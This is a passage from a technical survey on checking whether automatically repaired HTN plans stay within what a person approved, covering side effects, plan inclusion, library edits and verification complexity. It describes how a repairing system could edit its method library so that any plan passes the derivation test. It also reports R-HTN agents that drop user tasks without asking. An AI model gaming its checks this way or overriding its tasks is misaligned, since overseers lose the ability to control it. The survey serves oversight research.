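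A stricter test uses what Olz and colleagues call mentioned effects, which are all the effects of any action in any refinement, even those a later step undoes. They include plaintext, so the upload fails this test unless the person accepts a temporary unencrypted file. Mentioned effects are easier to compute but produce more alarms. In some of the competition domains, fewer than half of the mentioned positive or negative effects were possible at the end of the task. For a few sensitive facts, the designer can instead require that they stay false at every step. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) develops planning techniques for this kind of constraint.

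The test has to cover abandoned attempts as well. Suppose a backup takes 40 GB and the person has accepted up to 50 GB of local storage. (Quantities need numeric variables instead of true-or-false facts, but the comparison is the same.) If the first copy is corrupt and the system makes a second without deleting it, each attempt stays within the limit, but together they use 80 GB. If the system switches to the upload instead, the final state has both a useless local file and records on an outside server, a combination that neither method produces alone. Checking only the new method would miss both problems, so the system should add up the effects of everything it has done since the approval.

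Starting the comparison from the current state causes a different problem, because it misses effects that are already true. If the other company already holds last year's records, the fact offsite is true before the repair begins, and uploading this year's records changes nothing in the model. The designer can avoid this by using a separate fact for each set of records and each company. The state-independent definition of possible effects also avoids it, because it considers every state from which the method could start.

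The profile should list reversibility separately, since a person may accept an effect only because it can be undone. In a planning model, a fact is permanent if some action can make it true and no action can make it false. This is easy to check in the table of actions, provided the designer has described accurately what each action achieves. For example, an action called request-deletion shouldn't make offsite false, because the operator can't confirm that the company has deleted every copy.

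Somebody also has to write the profile. Limiting it to the effects of the originally planned method is simple but strict, and would rule out the upload for everyone who first saw a plan with a local copy. Including every possible effect of BackUp is too lenient, because every method in the library at the time of approval would then pass automatically. The longer list is more useful as something to show the reviewer, who can read "BackUp may use local disk space or place customer records with another company" and strike out either effect without reading any methods.

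### Plans that minimise side effects

Research on planning without hierarchies usually tries to minimize side effects and has no list of accepted ones. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) informally defines a side effect as any change to the state that the goal did not explicitly prescribe. The formal definition compares the first and last states. Any fact that changes from true to false is a side effect, and so is any fact that changes from false to true, unless it belongs to the goal. A "fluent-preserving" plan reaches the goal with the fewest such changes.

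When the goal is backed-up, the local copy (copy, check) has two side effects, which are copied and space-used. The upload (export, encrypt, upload) has three, which are exported, encrypted and offsite. The local copy is preferred because it has fewer, but that is mostly an accident of how the actions were modelled. If the designer had modelled the whole upload as one action, its only side effect would be offsite, and the upload would be preferred. Klassen and colleagues note that their count does not separate harmful changes from harmless ones, and that a designer could give some facts more weight.

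They also offer a definition that depends less on how the designer divides up the actions. A plan has a goal side effect if another agent could reach some goal before the plan ran and can't afterwards. Their example is a robot truck that drives to a factory and leaves oil on every square it touches. Animals can't cross the oily squares, so the direct route cuts off all three goals that a beaver and a raccoon might have. The truck can clean up to three squares, and a route that uses this ability cuts off only one goal. After the truck takes that route, the raccoon can still reach its fountain, but not by the path it had planned. Klassen and colleagues count the loss of that path separately, as a policy side effect.

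Similarly, in the upgrade case, suppose another team wants to run a load test on the idle standby server. An in-place upgrade leaves the server free, but install-on-standby takes it, and no action in the table frees it again. The method swap that dealt with the hung service therefore has a goal side effect on the other team. This analysis leaves out the customers who lose access during an in-place upgrade, because Klassen and colleagues assume that other agents act only after the plan has finished.

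Choosing the method with the smallest side effects does not limit how large those effects can be. When the disk is full, the upload is the only way left to do BackUp, so it has the smallest side effects of any available method, and a system that only minimises side effects will upload the records without asking. The profile test prevents this upload. Minimisation is more useful afterwards, for choosing among substitutes that have passed the test.

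The goal-based definition also needs some adjustment for HTN planning, where a problem may have no goal state. Without one, every change would count as a side effect, including the backup itself. An abstract task's stated effects can take the place of the goal, because they record which changes the person asked for. The legality criteria rely on these same stated effects but don't limit side effects.

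### Effects missing from the model

The most serious objection is that all these tests depend on the table of actions. In the original table, upload's only effect was to make backed-up true. With that table, offsite isn't a possible effect of any method, so the profile test passes even though the records leave the building.

Better modelling won't remove the problem entirely. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, argue that every model of a complex real setting is incomplete, whether a person writes it or a machine learns it. Planning models may be especially incomplete. Klassen and colleagues observe that designers usually build them by hand for a specific task, often without the symbols needed to represent side effects. A designer who wants a planner to find working backups has no reason to model who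 else can read them.

Models learned from data might have much larger vocabularies. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, suggest that a planner with such a model could recognise side effects that its users had not thought of. They also warn that people who state goals for an unfamiliar and detailed model are more likely to leave something out. A learned model can also be wrong about effects, even if it includes more facts.

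Part of the problem is that planning models assume an action changes only the facts listed in its description, so a blank cell in the table means "no effect". A reviewer could reject this convention for side-effect checks and read a blank as "unknown", which the test would treat as a possible effect. The designer would then have to state, for every action and every watched fact, whether the action changes it. Under this rule, the original upload action would have failed the test because its entry for offsite was blank. This takes more work, but only for the watched facts, and there may be only a few.

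It doesn't help with a fact nobody thought to monitor. The other company's servers might be in a country where the law forbids storing these records, and no entry in the table would reveal it. Some protection has to come from outside the planner, such as a firewall that blocks outgoing transfers of customer data regardless of what the model contains. But a firewall covers only the channels it controls, and someone still has to realise that the records might leave.

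## Changes to abstract tasks, goals or the method library

If a firewall blocks the upload while the disk is full, neither method for BackUp can finish, and no refinement of the approved plan will run. The system can stop and ask. It can also drop BackUp, replace it with another task, settle for a lesser goal, or give BackUp a new method. After such a change, a new plan may pass the derivation test, because the test compares it with the abstract plan and library the system now uses.

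### Approved tasks and approved goals

*Change the World* (Lin and Bercher, 2021) lists reaching the goal and deriving from the initial tasks as separate conditions on a solution, and a plan can meet either one without the other.

Suppose the person approved the three tasks and the goal {backed-up, upgraded, announced, running}. Suppose also that PostNotice consists of one action, banner, which makes announced true. The plan copy, check, stop, install, start, banner reaches the goal, but it doesn't refine the approved tasks, because no method for Announce contains banner.

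The reverse happened when the service hung after the backup. The standby repair refines all three tasks but leaves running false.

Whether the banner is good enough depends on why the person wanted an email. If a contract with customers requires written notice, the banner isn't enough, and the fact "announced" is too coarse to distinguish it from an email. Someone who approved both the tasks and the goal needs a system that checks both.

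### Plan inclusion

To judge a change to the abstract plan itself, we can compare everything the old and new versions allow. Let ref(P) be the set of action sequences that a planner can derive from an abstract plan P with the given library, that can run from the given state, and that reach P's goal if it has one. A revised plan P′ is included in P if

ref(P′) ⊆ ref(P).

The approved upgrade allows 24 sequences. Several changes compare with it as follows:

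| Change to the approved plan | Sequences allowed | Of these, outside the original 24 | Included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require Upgrade ≺ Announce | 4 | 0 | yes |
| Replace BackUp with LocalBackUp, whose only method is (copy, check) | 11 | 0 | yes |
| Add copied to the goal | 11 | 0 | yes |
| Replace Announce with Notify, whose only method is (email) | 24 | 0 | yes |
| Replace Announce with Inform, whose methods are (email) and (banner) | 48 | 24 | no |
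| Replace Announce with PostNotice | 24 | 24 | no |
| Remove Announce | 4 | 4 | no |
| Add DeleteOldVersions, a single action, at the end | 24 | 24 | no |
| Replace Upgrade with Patch, a single action | 9 | 9 | no |

A change passes if it only reduces the set of action sequences the person approved, and fails if it allows new ones. The number of steps doesn't matter. Removing Announce shortens the plan but fails, because every approved sequence contains an email. Adding a task also fails, because every sequence then contains an action the person never approved. Renaming a task passes if the new name has the same methods.

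Strengthening a goal by adding facts always passes, because any plan that reaches the larger set of facts also reaches the smaller one. Weakening a goal can fail. If the approved goal had included the fact copied, the person would have approved only 11 sequences, and dropping that fact would also allow the 13 sequences that upload the records. But dropping the fact announced changes nothing as long as the task Announce stays. The security patch from the list of revisions, shown in the last row of the table, shares no sequence with the approved plan.

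Inclusion is a stricter test than checking whether one proposed plan is among the approved 24, because it covers everything the system may do later under the revised plan. A system that replaces Announce with Inform might still send the email this time, and that detailed plan would pass the weaker test. But the next repair could use the banner without anyone noticing a change.

The result also depends on the state. If the website is down, banner can't run, so Inform allows the same 24 sequences as Announce and appears to be included, but it is not included once the website is back. A system should therefore compare the plans from every state in which it might have to act, or repeat the comparison at each repair. On the whole-history reading, a comparison made partway through execution covers only the sequences that begin with the actions already executed. With a recursive library the sets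 can be infinite, and whether a computer can compare them is a separate problem.

A change can pass and still be harmful. Narrowing BackUp to the upload leaves 13 of the 24 sequences and passes, but it makes a possible transfer of customer records certain. Detecting that requires the side-effect profile.

### Refinement as program inclusion

Andreas Herzig, Laurent Perrussel and Zhanhao Xiao worked out a logical version of inclusion, which Xiao (2017), in *Refinement of Intentions*, presents at length. It uses propositional dynamic logic, which treats every task as a program and every program as a relation between the states before and after it runs. The formula π′ ⊑ π means that every execution of π′ is also an execution of π. A method that breaks task α into steps π becomes the formula

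⟨α⟩⊤ → π ⊑ α,

which reads: if α can be executed at all, then every execution of π is an execution of α.

Tasks in this account have preconditions and postconditions, and Xiao proposes two postulates for them:

- Soundness: whenever the task's precondition holds, every refinement ends with its postcondition true.
- Completeness: whenever the task's precondition holds, at least one refinement can run.

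The designer of Upgrade has to choose between a postcondition that may fail and a task that is unavailable after a hang. The postcondition is that upgraded and running are both true. If Upgrade has no precondition, the library is unsound, because after the hang the standby method can run and leave running false. If the designer makes running a precondition, Upgrade becomes sound, since both methods end with the service up. It is also complete, because stop, install and start can run whenever the service is running. But the hang then makes Upgrade inapplicable, so the standby repair no longer counts as a refinement.

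Xiao's example is a trip from A to B, either on foot or by taxi, where taking a taxi means riding and then paying. The taxi task requires only that the traveller be at A. A traveller without money satisfies that precondition but can't complete the task's only refinement, so the task violates completeness. A weaker version of this postulate makes an exception when no sequence of actions could achieve the task's postcondition. The taxi task violates this version too, since the traveller could walk to B.

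In the same example, Xiao observes that the logic counts riding without paying as a way of going from A to B, although no decomposition produces it. A relation between states records only where an execution starts and ends, and riding without paying ends in the same state as walking, with the traveller at B and the money still in hand. In the upgrade, a backup taken after the installation ends in the same state as one taken before, so this kind of inclusion can't enforce the approved ordering. Comparing sets of action sequences can enforce it, so the definition above uses them.

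### Plans that permit nothing

After the service hangs, three sequences remain, all using the standby server. If the system adds the condition "running" to the goal, no sequences remain. The empty set is a subset of every set, so the revised plan, which permits no sequences, is still included in the approved one.

The inclusion test limits what a plan may do but doesn't require it to do anything, so even an empty plan passes. Similarly, soundness without completeness accepts a task that has no refinements. An empty plan is obviously not an improvement, but milder cases are easier to miss. For example, narrowing BackUp to the local copy passes the test but removes the fallback the person was counting on if the disk filled up.

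Modal transition systems, which Kim Larsen introduced for specifying software, add the missing requirement. *On the specification of modal systems* (2024) describes such a system as having states and two kinds of transition between them, "must" and "may", where every must transition is also a may transition. A refinement can delete may transitions or turn them into must transitions. *Modal Interface Automata* (2013) requires the refinement to match every must transition of the specification, and the specification to match every may transition of the refinement. Transitions that are neither must nor may are forbidden.

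*A Generic Approach to Quantitative Verification* (2022) illustrates this with an email system that must be able to receive and deliver messages and may check them before delivery. An implementation that always checks messages and one that never does are both acceptable, but one that can't deliver them is not.

For the upgrade, with Announce placed last to keep the picture simple, the person could approve this, where the dotted line is a may transition:

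```
0 ──BackUp──> 1 ──Upgrade──> 2 ──Announce──> 3 ··PostNotice··> 4
```

The system may drop PostNotice or commit to it. It can't delete BackUp, which is required, or add DeleteOldVersions, which is forbidden. The plan that permits nothing fails at state 0.

A must transition requires the system to keep a step available, though a particular run need not take it. If copy and export are both must transitions from the same state, a revised plan has to keep both ways of starting a backup, so the fallback stays available. A requirement to keep at least one of them, no matter which, needs an extended version with disjunctive must transitions. If a failure makes a required step impossible, no refinement exists and the system has to go back to the person.

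### Confidentiality under refinement

A revised plan can reveal confidential information even if the approved plan allowed every run that remains. Suppose the old version may have a security flaw, and the company doesn't want outsiders to learn whether it does. Customers can see whether the email or the outage came first. The approved plan allows either order whether or not the flaw exists. The revised plan emails customers before the outage if there is a flaw and after it otherwise, so the order reveals whether the flaw exists.

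| Old version has the flaw | Email | Approved plan | Revised plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | first | allowed | allowed |
| yes | last | allowed | excluded |
| no | first | allowed | excluded |
| no | last | allowed | allowed |

Under the approved plan, a customer who gets the email first can't tell whether the flaw exists. The revision leaves only two of the four possible runs. Each is acceptable by itself, but without the other two, the customer can tell from the timing of the email whether the flaw exists.

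An ordinary property, such as "the backup precedes the installation", is true or false of a single run. If it holds for every run in a set, it holds for every run in a subset, so inclusion preserves it. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) uses its title as the name for properties of whole sets of runs, such as secure information flow. The confidentiality rule in the example is a hyperproperty because it requires every run with the flaw to have a counterpart without it that looks the same from outside, and vice versa. Deleting runs can break this rule, a loss of security that *Shadowing the Isabelle Insider and Infrastructure Framework* (Kammüller, 2024) calls the "refinement paradox".

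Refining software can also expose information. *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (2019) describes a program that shares a stack, a simple data store, among several threads. If the stack performs each operation in one step, no scheduler can force a public variable to reveal a secret one. A faster concurrent stack refines the first but allows a scheduler to force that leak. In *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025), a message-sending routine leaks information through a counter that it updates partway through, although the completed routine violates nothing. The file that is unencrypted between export and encrypt is similarly exposed.

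Some properties of sets of runs do survive narrowing. *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction* (2018) calls a hyperproperty subset-closed if, when a set of runs satisfies it, every subset does too. "All runs look the same to customers" is subset-closed. A person who cares about the leak could therefore approve a plan whose visible steps always come in one order, and no later narrowing would reveal the flaw through that order.

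Repairs are especially prone to such leaks because they respond to something that happened. The company that receives the upload can infer that the local disk is full. Usually that doesn't matter, and most upgrade plans need no rule about it.

### Edits to the method library

In the last revision on the list, the system adds a third method for BackUp, a one-action disk snapshot. If the snapshot can always run, the approved plan now allows 33 sequences instead of 24. The abstract plan is still BackUp, Upgrade, Announce, so a comparison that uses the new library on both sides shows no difference.

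The definition of inclusion therefore has to specify the libraries. Write ref(P, M) for the sequences that P allows under library M. If the person approved P under M and the system now has P′ and M′, the test is

ref(P′, M′) ⊆ ref(P, M).

Removing a method passes, and adding the snapshot fails.

Lin and Bercher (2021) study edits made for the opposite purpose. A user supplies a plan that they insist should be a solution, the planner rejects it, and the problem is to find changes to the model that make the plan valid. This helps designers find mistakes in a method library. In the part of the paper on methods, every method's steps have a fixed order, and an edit inserts an action into a method or deletes one.

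If a repairing system uses these edits on its own plans, the derivation test no longer protects anyone. The plan copy, stop, install, start, email never tests the backup, but it becomes derivable if the system deletes check from the method (copy, check). The plan the person originally saw, which includes check, is then no longer derivable, because the edit alters the method instead of adding one. Four deletions, which empty the methods (copy, check) and (install-on-standby, switch), make the email alone a valid refinement of all three tasks. Any executable sequence can become valid, since the system can empty one method for BackUp and one for Upgrade, then write the whole sequence into the method for Announce.

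Lin and Bercher also consider editing actions when a plan can't run. An edit may delete a precondition, delete a negative effect or add a positive one. For example, a system could delete disk-free from the precondition of copy. The local backup would then run in the model, even though the real disk was still full. The smallest set of edits can be found in polynomial time if only deletions are allowed, but the problem becomes NP-complete if edits may also add effects.

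Deciding whether suitable edits to the methods exist is NP-complete, even when the user also supplies the sequence of methods that should have produced the plan. The problem can be solved in polynomial time if each method in that sequence refines a different task and the initial network contains no actions. It is then the same as finding the fewest insertions and deletions that turn one string into another.

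By comparison, Lutalo and Bercher (2026) point out in *Automated Repair of Totally-Ordered Hierarchical Task Network Domains via Context-Free Grammars* that finding a plan with a fixed-order library is EXPTIME-complete. So in the worst case, changing the library to fit a given plan is no harder than finding a plan, and probably much easier.

Lutalo and Bercher used a language model to propose the edits. They took competition libraries from which earlier researchers had randomly deleted actions, along with plans that the intact libraries could generate. A program removed the parts of each library that could not contribute to the plan. The model received the rest, with every name replaced by a number or a code. It could only insert actions. A parser then checked whether the edited library could generate the plan.

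OpenAI's o4-mini solved 145 of the 156 problems, while the better of two conventional search methods solved 76. In nine of the model's 11 failures, the plan still could not be derived after the repair. In the other two, the model made edits that the instructions prohibited. The smallest possible repair was known for 57 problems, and the model found a repair of that size for 42 of them.

In these tests the plan was correct by construction and only the library was damaged, but a repaired plan isn't guaranteed to be correct. The prompt left out preconditions and effects, because inserting actions into methods can't make an unexecutable plan executable, and the coded names hid what each action did. The parser can confirm that the plan derives from the edited library, but not that the new method is a reasonable way to do the task. Lutalo and Bercher also mention a planner, ChatHTN, that queries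 a language model for a new decomposition whenever no existing method is suitable, which in effect extends the library during the run.

If a repair makes a plan valid by editing the method library, the plan no longer refines what the person approved. They approved a task name along with its methods, whether or not they had read them, and editing the library changes what that name means. The library should therefore be frozen when the person approves the plan, or changes to it should require separate approval.

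Libraries have gaps, like the one that ruled out the satellite's second calibration, so the system will sometimes have to ask a person to approve a new method. These requests can be short, such as "BackUp may also be a disk snapshot", and an approval covers every later use of the method, not just one repaired plan. Edits that only narrow the refinement space don't need approval, provided they leave the required steps available.

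A person may also agree to let an operations team define BackUp and to accept any methods the team publishes later. This approval is coherent as long as the system that needs the repair doesn't write the methods.

Examples can also limit the edits. In their later paper on correcting libraries, Lin and Bercher let the designer supply a white list of plans that must be valid and a black list of plans that must not be. A reviewer could put the untested backup and the solitary email on the black list. The lists are finite, so a plan that sends the email twice would still get through unless someone had thought to blacklist it.

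### R-HTN

*R-HTN* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) describes "rebellious" agents that carry out a user's tasks but can change the task list to comply with built-in directives. A directive is a test on a single state, such as whether a drone is inside a hazardous zone. Before each action, the agent checks the current state and the state it predicts will follow. If either violates a directive, a procedure written for that domain returns a new task list, and the agent continues planning from there.

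Suppose a drone's task list is "move down, then reach the pink square", and the square below is hazardous. The procedure replaces "down" with the safe move that ends nearest the target, here "left". The drone still has the task of reaching the pink square, but the new step comes from the procedure, not from a method. In a second test domain, a game character collects gold and avoids monsters. If a monster is standing on the assigned gold, the character abandons the task.

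Muñoz-Avila and colleagues compared three kinds of agent in simulation, running 100 episodes per setting. With five drones and one destination each, agents that revised their lists reached an average of 4 to 4.5 destinations, compared with 2 to 2.5 for agents that stopped at a violation and waited for the user, and 2 to 3 for agents that ignored the directives. Agents of the first two kinds never entered a hazardous zone. This was achievable because the simulation never placed a zone on top of a drone and always left a gap to fly through.

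Abandoning the gold fails inclusion if only the user's tasks count, because the revised list omits a task. The result changes if the person approved the directives and the repair procedure along with the tasks. Collecting the gold is then optional, and meeting a monster is forbidden. The agents don't ask before dropping a task, and Muñoz-Avila and colleagues leave to future work both explanations and a way for users to override a refusal.

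In the upgrade, a directive against offsite would take effect late. With the disk full, export and encrypt both pass the check, and the agent notices the problem only when upload is the next action. An agent that stops at a violation would wait there, leaving an encrypted file behind but doing no harm to the service. An agent that revises the plan might get back the list Upgrade, Announce, which satisfies the directive by omitting the backup. With a second directive, against being upgraded without a backup, the agent would catch this just before install, after stop has already taken the service down. If one action would violate two directives, the agent picks one arbitrarily and repairs the list for it.

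## Checking one finished plan

Suppose a system proposes one repaired plan, complete down to the last action, while the approved plan and the method library stay fixed. Plan verification is the problem of deciding whether the repaired plan is a solution. An agent that rewrites its own task list, by contrast, also changes the standard for judging its plans.

Checking a finished plan is easy in classical planning. A program simulates the actions in order, checking each action's preconditions before applying it and the goal at the end. An HTN verifier runs the same simulation, but it also has to find a decomposition tree whose leaves are the plan's actions, because a bare plan is only a list of action names.

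Behnke, Höller and Biundo (2015) proved in *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification* that this problem is NP-complete. A program can therefore always decide it, but nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm that works for every library. The result applies only to complete plans. If only the first few actions are known, deciding whether any solution begins with them is undecidable in general.

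### How long a derivation can be

For a problem to be in NP, every yes answer needs evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. The natural evidence here is the derivation, the list of method applications that leads from the approved plan to the actions. Each step is easy to check, but the list might be enormously long even for a short plan. One abstract task can turn into exactly one other, which turns into another, possibly in a circle. A task can also grow into a thousand others that all vanish later, because a method may have no steps. (A method that lets Announce decompose into nothing once the customers know is an example.)

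Behnke and colleagues remove both kinds of detour. A program first works out which abstract tasks can decompose into nothing, which takes polynomial time. The derivation can then delete such a task as soon as it appears, so the network never shrinks. A step that leaves the network the same size replaces one task with another. A long enough run of these replacements must return to an earlier network, and the derivation can skip that loop. A plan with n actions and a library with c abstract task names therefore needs fewer than n(c + 1) intermediate networks.

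For the upgrade, we can add a top task, Plan, whose only method is (BackUp, Upgrade, Announce). With six actions and four abstract names, the limit is 30. The actual derivation takes four steps, one for each abstract task.

### Why the derivation can be hard to find

The hardness proof reduces vertex cover, another NP-complete problem, to a question about a plan. Given some servers and the cables between them, the vertex cover problem is to decide whether k servers are enough to touch every cable. One example has three servers in a row, with one cable from A to B and one from B to C, and k equal to 1.

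The plan to verify contains ping-A, ping-B and ping-C, twice each because there are two cables. These actions have no preconditions or effects. The abstract plan contains four tasks in no particular order:

- Each of the two cables has a task that becomes a single ping of the server at either end.
- Each of the two servers to be left out of the cover has a task that becomes two pings of one server, which can be any of the three.

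The tasks for the left-out servers use up every ping of two servers, so both cable tasks must ping the remaining one. That works only if the remaining server is B, which touches both cables. The plan is therefore derivable exactly when one server is enough. For larger covers, the construction adds filler tasks that use up the leftover pings.

Checking a plan can be hard even if the library has no recursion, ordering constraints or deep hierarchy. The problem also remains NP-complete if the planner may insert extra actions. The difficulty comes from having to match many tasks to actions with the same name. In the upgrade library, each action belongs to only one method, so a verifier can tell from the plan's actions which methods were used.

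### Libraries as grammars

Verification takes polynomial time if every method's steps have a fixed order and the approved tasks do too. A library of such methods is a context-free grammar in different notation, which is a set of rules that each replace one symbol with a sequence of symbols. The rules are applied until only letters remain.

Abstract tasks correspond to the grammar's replaceable symbols, called nonterminals, methods to its rules, and actions to its letters. A finished plan derives from the approved plan exactly when the grammar can generate the finished plan's string of actions, and deciding that is ordinary parsing.

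The fixed order matters because it keeps each task's actions in an unbroken run. In the plan the person approved, the email can come between stop and install, splitting up Upgrade's actions. The example below therefore puts Announce last.

Lin, Behnke and colleagues, in *On Total-Order HTN Plan Verification with Method Preconditions*, adapted a standard parser, the CYK algorithm (named after Cocke, Younger and Kasami). It needs rules with at most two symbols on the right, so longer methods have to go through helper tasks. Rest, FinishBackUp and FinishUpgrade are the helpers here:

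```
Plan          → BackUp Rest
Rest          → Upgrade Announce
BackUp        → copy check
BackUp        → export FinishBackUp
FinishBackUp  → encrypt upload
Upgrade       → stop FinishUpgrade
FinishUpgrade → install start
Upgrade       → install-on-standby switch
Announce      → email
```

### The parsing table

The algorithm fills in a table with one entry for every unbroken run of actions in the plan. The entry A[i, j] contains every task that can produce exactly the actions from number i to number j. For a single action, it contains the action itself and any task that can become that action alone. For a longer run, the algorithm tries every place to cut the run in two and looks for a rule that joins the parts:

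A[i, j] = { Z | Z → X Y is a rule, X ∈ A[i, k], Y ∈ A[k + 1, j], i ≤ k < j }

The table below shows the result for the plan (copy, check, stop, install, start, email). Rows give the first action of the run and columns give the last.

| | copy | check | stop | install | start | email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **copy** | copy | BackUp | – | – | – | Plan |
| **check** | | check | – | – | – | – |
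| **stop** | | | stop | – | Upgrade | Rest |
| **install** | | | | install | FinishUpgrade | – |
| **start** | | | | | start | – |
| **email** | | | | | | email, Announce |

Copy and check combine into BackUp, and install and start combine into FinishUpgrade. Adding stop before FinishUpgrade gives Upgrade, and adding the email after Upgrade gives Rest. The top right entry covers the whole plan. Cutting the plan after check gives BackUp on the left and Rest on the right, which combine into Plan. The plan is therefore derivable, and tracing the rules back from that entry recovers the decomposition tree.

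The plan with the retry is copy, copy, check, stop, install, start, email. Its last six actions are the same as before, so the entry for actions 2 to 7 contains Plan. To fill the entry for all seven actions, the verifier tries six cuts. A cut after the first copy leaves copy on the left and Plan on the right, and no rule joins those. Every other cut leaves a left part that begins with copy, copy, and no task produces such a run. The entry stays empty, so the verifier rejects the plan. The table also helps with diagnosis because it shows that everything except the first copy parses.

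If the designer had included the recursive method (copy, BackUp), the first three actions would form a BackUp and the whole plan would parse. The refinement space would then be infinite, but the verifier would have only one more rule to check.

### Cost and method preconditions

A plan with six actions has 35 combinations of a run and a cut, and one with 1,000 actions has about 167 million. Lin and colleagues give the running time as O(|M| × n³), where |M| is the number of methods and n is the length of the plan. In practice the number of methods can be the bigger obstacle, because some benchmark problems have more than 10,000 methods, while plans normally have fewer than 1,000 actions. The verifier therefore indexes the methods by their pair of steps to avoid searching the whole library at each cut.

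The textbook version of CYK also forbids rules that replace one abstract task with exactly one other. Eliminating these rules can make a library quadratically larger, because every task in a chain of replacements needs its own copy of the methods at the end of the chain. Lin and colleagues keep the rules and find the chains by searching a graph.

Methods, unlike grammar rules, often have preconditions, so the verifier first simulates the plan and records the state before every action. Before it adds a task to A[i, j], it checks that the method's precondition holds in the state just before action i. Suppose again that (stop, install, start) requires copied. If we ignore preconditions, the plan (export, encrypt, upload, stop, install, start, email) parses. But copied is false just before stop, so the verifier can't add Upgrade for the run from stop to start, and the plan fails.

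For a repaired plan, the simulation has to include whatever went wrong. Otherwise the verifier tests the later preconditions against states that never occurred.

Lin and colleagues tested their verifier on plans from the 2020 planning competition, with a limit of ten minutes per plan. The verifier confirmed 10,917 of 10,961 valid plans and rejected all 1,406 invalid ones. An earlier parser, which allowed methods of any length, confirmed 9,158 and rejected 1,301. When Lin and colleagues deleted all method preconditions from the models, 343 of the invalid plans became valid, so a verifier that ignored those preconditions would have wrongly accepted almost a quarter of the invalid plans.

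A polynomial-time verifier can still take too long. Without method preconditions, the new verifier confirmed only 88% of the valid plans within its limits, presumably because each table entry held more tasks.

### Verifiers for partially ordered plans

When tasks can interleave, one task's actions need not be next to each other, so a table of unbroken runs is no longer enough. A plan with six actions has 21 unbroken runs but 63 non-empty subsets, and a plan with thirty has 465 runs and more than a billion subsets. Some verifiers still parse from the bottom up, while others translate the problem into a form that existing software can solve.

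*Compiling HTN Plan Verification Problems into HTN Planning Problems*, by Höller, Wichlacz and colleagues, adapts their plan-repair translation to plan verification. The position markers now cover the whole plan, and the goal requires the last marker. Every action outside the plan gets a precondition that can never be true. An ordinary planner can solve the resulting problem exactly when the original plan is valid, and its solution includes a decomposition tree.

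A different translation produces a logical formula for a SAT solver, a program that searches for truth values that make the formula true. *Accelerating SAT-Based HTN Plan Verification by Exploiting Data Structures from HTN Planning*, by Lin, Behnke and Bercher, uses a formula that covers every decomposition tree up to some height K. Its variables stand for statements such as "this node uses the method (copy, check)" and "the plan's second action is this leaf". If no values satisfy the formula, the verifier increases K and tries again.

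The verifier also needs a maximum value of K at which to stop. A simple maximum is 2n(c + 1), which comes to 60 for the upgrade, although the tree has only two levels below Plan. Calculating a tighter maximum takes more computation.

The SAT verifier's test set had 1,211 valid plans from the competition and 339 invalid ones. Of the invalid plans, 138 came from early versions of the competing planners. The experimenters made the other 201 by taking 300 valid plans, randomly adding an action, deleting one or swapping two in each, and discarding the roughly one third that were still valid. These altered plans probably resemble a bad repair more closely than the plans from early planner versions do.

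| Verifier | Valid plans confirmed (of 1,211) | Invalid plans rejected (of 339) |
|---|---|---|
| New SAT verifier, tight maximum height | 1,206 | 339 |
| New SAT verifier, simple maximum height | 1,206 | 317 |
| Translation to planning, SAT-based planner | 1,201 | 64 |
| Translation to planning, forward-search planner | 1,115 | 300 |

The maximum height matters only for invalid plans, because the search stops as soon as it finds a tree. All 64 plans that the SAT-based planner rejected contained actions that didn't exist in the problem, and preprocessing caught them. The planner could not reject any plan that required real verification.

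The test left out the older verifiers because Höller and colleagues had already compared them with the translation to planning. That comparison used models without method preconditions, a feature the older verifiers did not support. Of the 1,243 valid plans, the translation confirmed 1,212 with its SAT-based planner, the parser confirmed 973, and the first SAT verifier confirmed 897. The parser rejected all 106 invalid plans, more than any other approach.

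For approvals, confirming good plans matters more than rejecting bad ones. If a verifier runs out of time, the system can treat the plan as unapproved and ask the person. This causes only a delay when the plan is bad, but it interrupts the person for no reason when the plan is good. By that standard, the SAT-based planner's 1,201 confirmations matter more than its failure to reject anything difficult.

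These verifiers all take a single sequence of actions, but a repair may leave part of the order open, such as when to send the email. *HTN Plan Verification by Qualitative Temporal Reasoning* (Schwartz and Wolter, 2026) describes a way to check a partially ordered plan directly. It represents each task as an interval of time that contains the intervals of its steps. Orderings and choices of method become constraints between intervals, and a solver determines whether all the constraints can hold together. The encoding covers only the derivation, so the system has to check separately that the actions can run.

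### Plans with few parallel strands

Lin, Olz and colleagues point out in *On the Computational Complexity of Plan Verification* that verification is still NP-complete when a person has approved every individual action in a plan with no abstract tasks, because matching a log to a plan is already that hard.

*A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (Brand, Ganian and colleagues, 2024) shows that checking a finished plan can be NP-complete even with only two action names. An example is deciding whether a shared log is a valid interleaving of several technicians' fixed checklists, each made up of copy and check steps.

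The proof applies only if the number of technicians can grow. If it stays constant, a program can go through the log in polynomial time and record which combinations of progress on the checklists are possible. With 20 steps per technician, there are 441 combinations for two technicians and more than 16 trillion for ten, so this method is of little practical use unless the number of technicians is small.

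Brand and colleagues measure this with the generalised partial order width. To compute it, we set aside every step that has no fixed order relative to any other step. The width is the size of the largest group of remaining steps in which no two have a fixed order. In the upgrade, the email is set aside and the other five actions form a chain, so the width is 1. A verifier for the plan the person approved could likewise remove the email and parse the rest.

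A large width is not always a problem. Suppose a step called freeze must come before 50 otherwise unordered steps. The width is 50, but every ordering constraint involves freeze. For plans without abstract tasks, Brand and colleagues give an algorithm whose running time grows steeply only with the number of such central steps. It tries every order of the central steps and then goes through the log. If several tasks could match an action, it picks the one that a central step will need soonest.

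Verifying a plan with abstract tasks also takes polynomial time if four numbers are constant: the width, the number of abstract tasks in the approved plan, the number of steps in the largest method, and the depth of decomposition. For the upgrade, the last three are 3, 3 and 1. Each task has at most two methods, so there are at most 2³ = 8 detailed networks to try, and the actual number is four. The result doesn't cover recursive libraries, where the depth has no limit.

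### Libraries with variables

The results so far assume that the library lists every task and action separately. Real libraries use variables, as in BackUp(service, disk), and planners usually replace the variables with every combination of objects before they start. With 100 services and 50 disks, this one task becomes 5,000 tasks. The number of tasks grows exponentially with the number of variables.

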